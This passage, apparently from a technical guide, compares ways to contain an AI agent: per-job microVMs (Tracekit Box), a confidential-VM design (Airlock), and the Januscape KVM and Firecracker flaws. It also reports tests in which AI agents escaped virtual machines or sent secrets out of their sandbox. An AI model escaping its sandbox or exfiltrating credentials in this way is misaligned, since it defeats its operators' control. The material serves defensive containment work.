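A virtual machine can instead take over the whole card, a method called passthrough. The driver then runs in the guest, so a flaw in it gives the attacker only the guest's kernel. The card's firmware and the host code that confines the card's memory access are still exposed. Other programs also can't use the card at the same time.

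In either case, only the model server should have access to the card, so that an attacker who controls the observer has to exploit a flaw in the server to reach the driver.

### Tracekit Box

An operator who starts a microVM for each job must still decide what may come out of it. Tracekit Box, an open-source program released in October 2026, combines a microVM for each job with limits on what may leave it. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card (Ghosh, *Tracekit Box*, 2026). The guest can communicate with the host only through vsock, a direct connection between a virtual machine and its host.

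A program on the host blocks each command started from the host, each outgoing connection and each file change by the agent until a separate program, the signer, approves it. The signer adds every decision to a signed record. The host program also adds the real keys to approved requests and records each use.

The system fails closed. It won't start without a signer, and if the signer stops responding, it refuses every new command and connection. It also stops the microVM if it can't save an important record.

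The agent's file changes come back as a patch, a list of differences from the original files. Nothing reaches the project until the signer has approved every file. Some files, including editor task files like the one in Pillar Security's Antigravity finding, also need the operator's explicit consent. The published list of files that need consent leaves out the hook settings and Python environments from the Cursor findings, but the signer could still reject those.

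Ghosh assumes that the attacker controls everything in the microVM, including its kernel, and trusts the host, the signer and the person who approves exceptions. The tests cover these parts:

- All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real virtualization hardware. They included a refused connection to a cloud metadata address and a blocked attempt to send a secret in the wrong part of a request.
- Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input, found nine flaws, all now fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record named the right one.
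- A demonstration produced 102 signed records. They covered 46 decisions, for 7 commands and 39 connections.

Scripted checks can't replace an attacker who looks for mistakes, and Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet put a capable agent inside and told it to get out. Ghosh also doesn't measure overhead. The 13 checks took 28.5 seconds, but that includes downloading an image and several deliberate waits.

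The first version runs Firecracker without the jailer and doesn't support graphics cards. It records what programs do inside the microVM only when they try to send something out. It limits which sites an agent may contact but not what the agent sends them. A valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the record, so the work itself may still have been harmful.

### Airlock

Tracekit Box depends on a trustworthy host. An attacker who escapes from the microVM may reach the program that holds the keys and enforces the rules. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a design that does not depend on a trustworthy host.

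It uses two confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's kernel. One contains the agent, and the other, the Airlock machine, contains the policy, the credentials and the log. Modified firmware connects the two directly. The agent's machine has no other network or storage, so every file request and connection goes through the Airlock machine.

Abdollahi and colleagues use an unusually severe threat model, in which the attacker controls the agent's whole virtual machine, and the host's operating system may be malicious and cooperate with the agent. They trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the Airlock machine. But that machine processes requests that the attacker writes, so a flaw in its code could expose the credentials.

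Airlock sends its log to an outside ledger that only accepts additions, so an attacker who later took over the Airlock machine could add false entries but not erase earlier ones. New encrypted web connections wait until the ledger has recorded them.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock's overhead by running the agent OpenClaw on 12 benchmark tasks, six times each. The baseline was a single confidential virtual machine that held both the agent and its controls.

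| Measurement | One virtual machine | Airlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (7% more) |
| Local work, excluding the model and web services | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (33% more) |
| Average time per task, with the outside ledger | Not applicable | 95.0 seconds |
| Bulk transfer between the agent and its controls | Baseline | 51% to 70% slower |

The 7% figure is approximate because the agent took a different number of steps each time. Airlock was even 4% faster on disk-heavy tasks. The 33% figure is a better measure of the overhead, but the agent spends most of each task waiting for the model.

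No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates them in software. They measured speed and based their security argument on analysis. They exclude physical attacks, attempts to stop the system from working, and misuse of approved services. They also say a cooperating host and agent could still exchange signals through timing. Airlock is worth following, but the operator of a forum observer can't install it yet.

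### Virtual machines have flaws too

On July 6, 2026, researchers disclosed Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw in KVM that had gone unnoticed for about 16 years, according to The Hacker News (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* explains that KVM could keep using memory it had already freed. An attacker with root in a guest could crash the host or possibly run code on it. Red Hat rates the severity 7.8 out of 10.

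The flaw depends on nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside it. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) reports that the flaw affected every Ubuntu release and advises administrators to turn nested virtualization off until they can install a fixed kernel on the host. The published attack code only crashes the host, though Arnold mentions claims of a full exploit.

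Google Cloud found no evidence of attacks on its customers and patched its machines while they were running, according to its *Security bulletins*. EGI rated the risk critical in *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) and gave research computing centers in Europe until July 15 to act or face suspension.

The observer's guest never needs to run its own virtual machine, so the operator can turn off nesting on a physical host without losing anything. On a rented cloud machine, Firecracker itself usually needs nesting. gVisor doesn't, so it is more convenient there.

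Firecracker has had flaws as well. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes one that might have let a root user in a guest run code on the host. It affected only an optional way of connecting devices, and running code on the host required further conditions. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fix it.

Capable attackers can exploit flaws before an advisory is published. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent escaped ordinary virtual machines through unpatched and previously unknown flaws. Against Firecracker, the agent only managed to crash the host.

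### The dispute over shared kernels

Many engineers think a container with a shared kernel is the wrong place for hostile code. AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) says the company "does not consider containers a security boundary" and doesn't use them to separate customers. The past year supports this view, since only one of the nine entries in UW–Madison's tracker of Linux flaws, Januscape, is in KVM.

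Others reply that most real harm comes through files and destinations the agent has permission to use, and a separate kernel doesn't block access to those. The attacks on Claude Cowork and Docker Sandboxes both worked without escaping the virtual machine, and in most of Pillar Security's findings the agent also stayed in its sandbox.

Red Hat tested both kinds of protection on three identical coding agents. One ran in a virtual machine, using Kata Containers. Another ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, NVIDIA's tool for enforcing rules on files and connections. The third had both.

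| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send secrets to an outside server | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use Copy Fail to alter files outside the container | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The choice of attacks largely determined the result, since each targeted something that only one of the products controls. Red Hat also sells the platform that combines them. But the test shows that neither protection can replace the other. OpenShell was especially exposed to Copy Fail because its own enforcement program shared a kernel with the agent.

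Published incidents aren't a representative sample, so it is hard to check whether "most" harm comes through permitted routes. The claim is plausible for coding agents, which need a writable project and access to many websites. For them, narrowing those permissions should probably come first. The forum observer has one proxy and 96 possible reports, so little is left to narrow. Its largest remaining weakness is the shared kernel, and a second kernel is worth the small overhead.

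### Which settings still matter inside a microVM

In a microVM, code that becomes root in the guest isn't root on the host. The settings now help keep an attacker from becoming root in the guest, which both Januscape and the Firecracker flaw required. If the observer runs as an ordinary user with no capabilities, the attacker has to find another flaw to become root before using either one.

| Setting | Needed with one microVM per post? | Reason |
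| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary user, no capabilities, `no-new-privileges` | Yes | Makes it harder to become root in the guest and attack KVM or Firecracker |
| Seccomp filter | Useful | Protects the guest kernel, but is no longer the host's main defense |
| Read-only files | Yes, on the host's side | Firecracker should attach the disk image as read-only, so that even guest root can't change it |
| No network | Yes | The microVM should have no network card, only a vsock connection to the model proxy |
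| Memory and processor limits | Yes, on the host's side | The microVM has a fixed size, but Firecracker itself needs limits too |
| Process limit | Mostly redundant | A fork bomb fills only the guest |
| `--ipc none` | Mostly redundant | The guest shares no such memory with other observers |
| User namespace for the observer | Mostly redundant | Guest user numbers mean nothing to the host, though Firecracker should run as an ordinary host user |
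| Deadline, proxy rules and the list of 96 reports | Yes | They limit time and data, which a second kernel doesn't |

If the operator reuses a microVM for several posts, most of the redundant settings become useful again, because they protect one post's observer from the next. For a public forum, gVisor is a sensible first step because the operator can keep the existing image and launcher. Private logs justify the extra work of a microVM, preferably on a dedicated physical machine.
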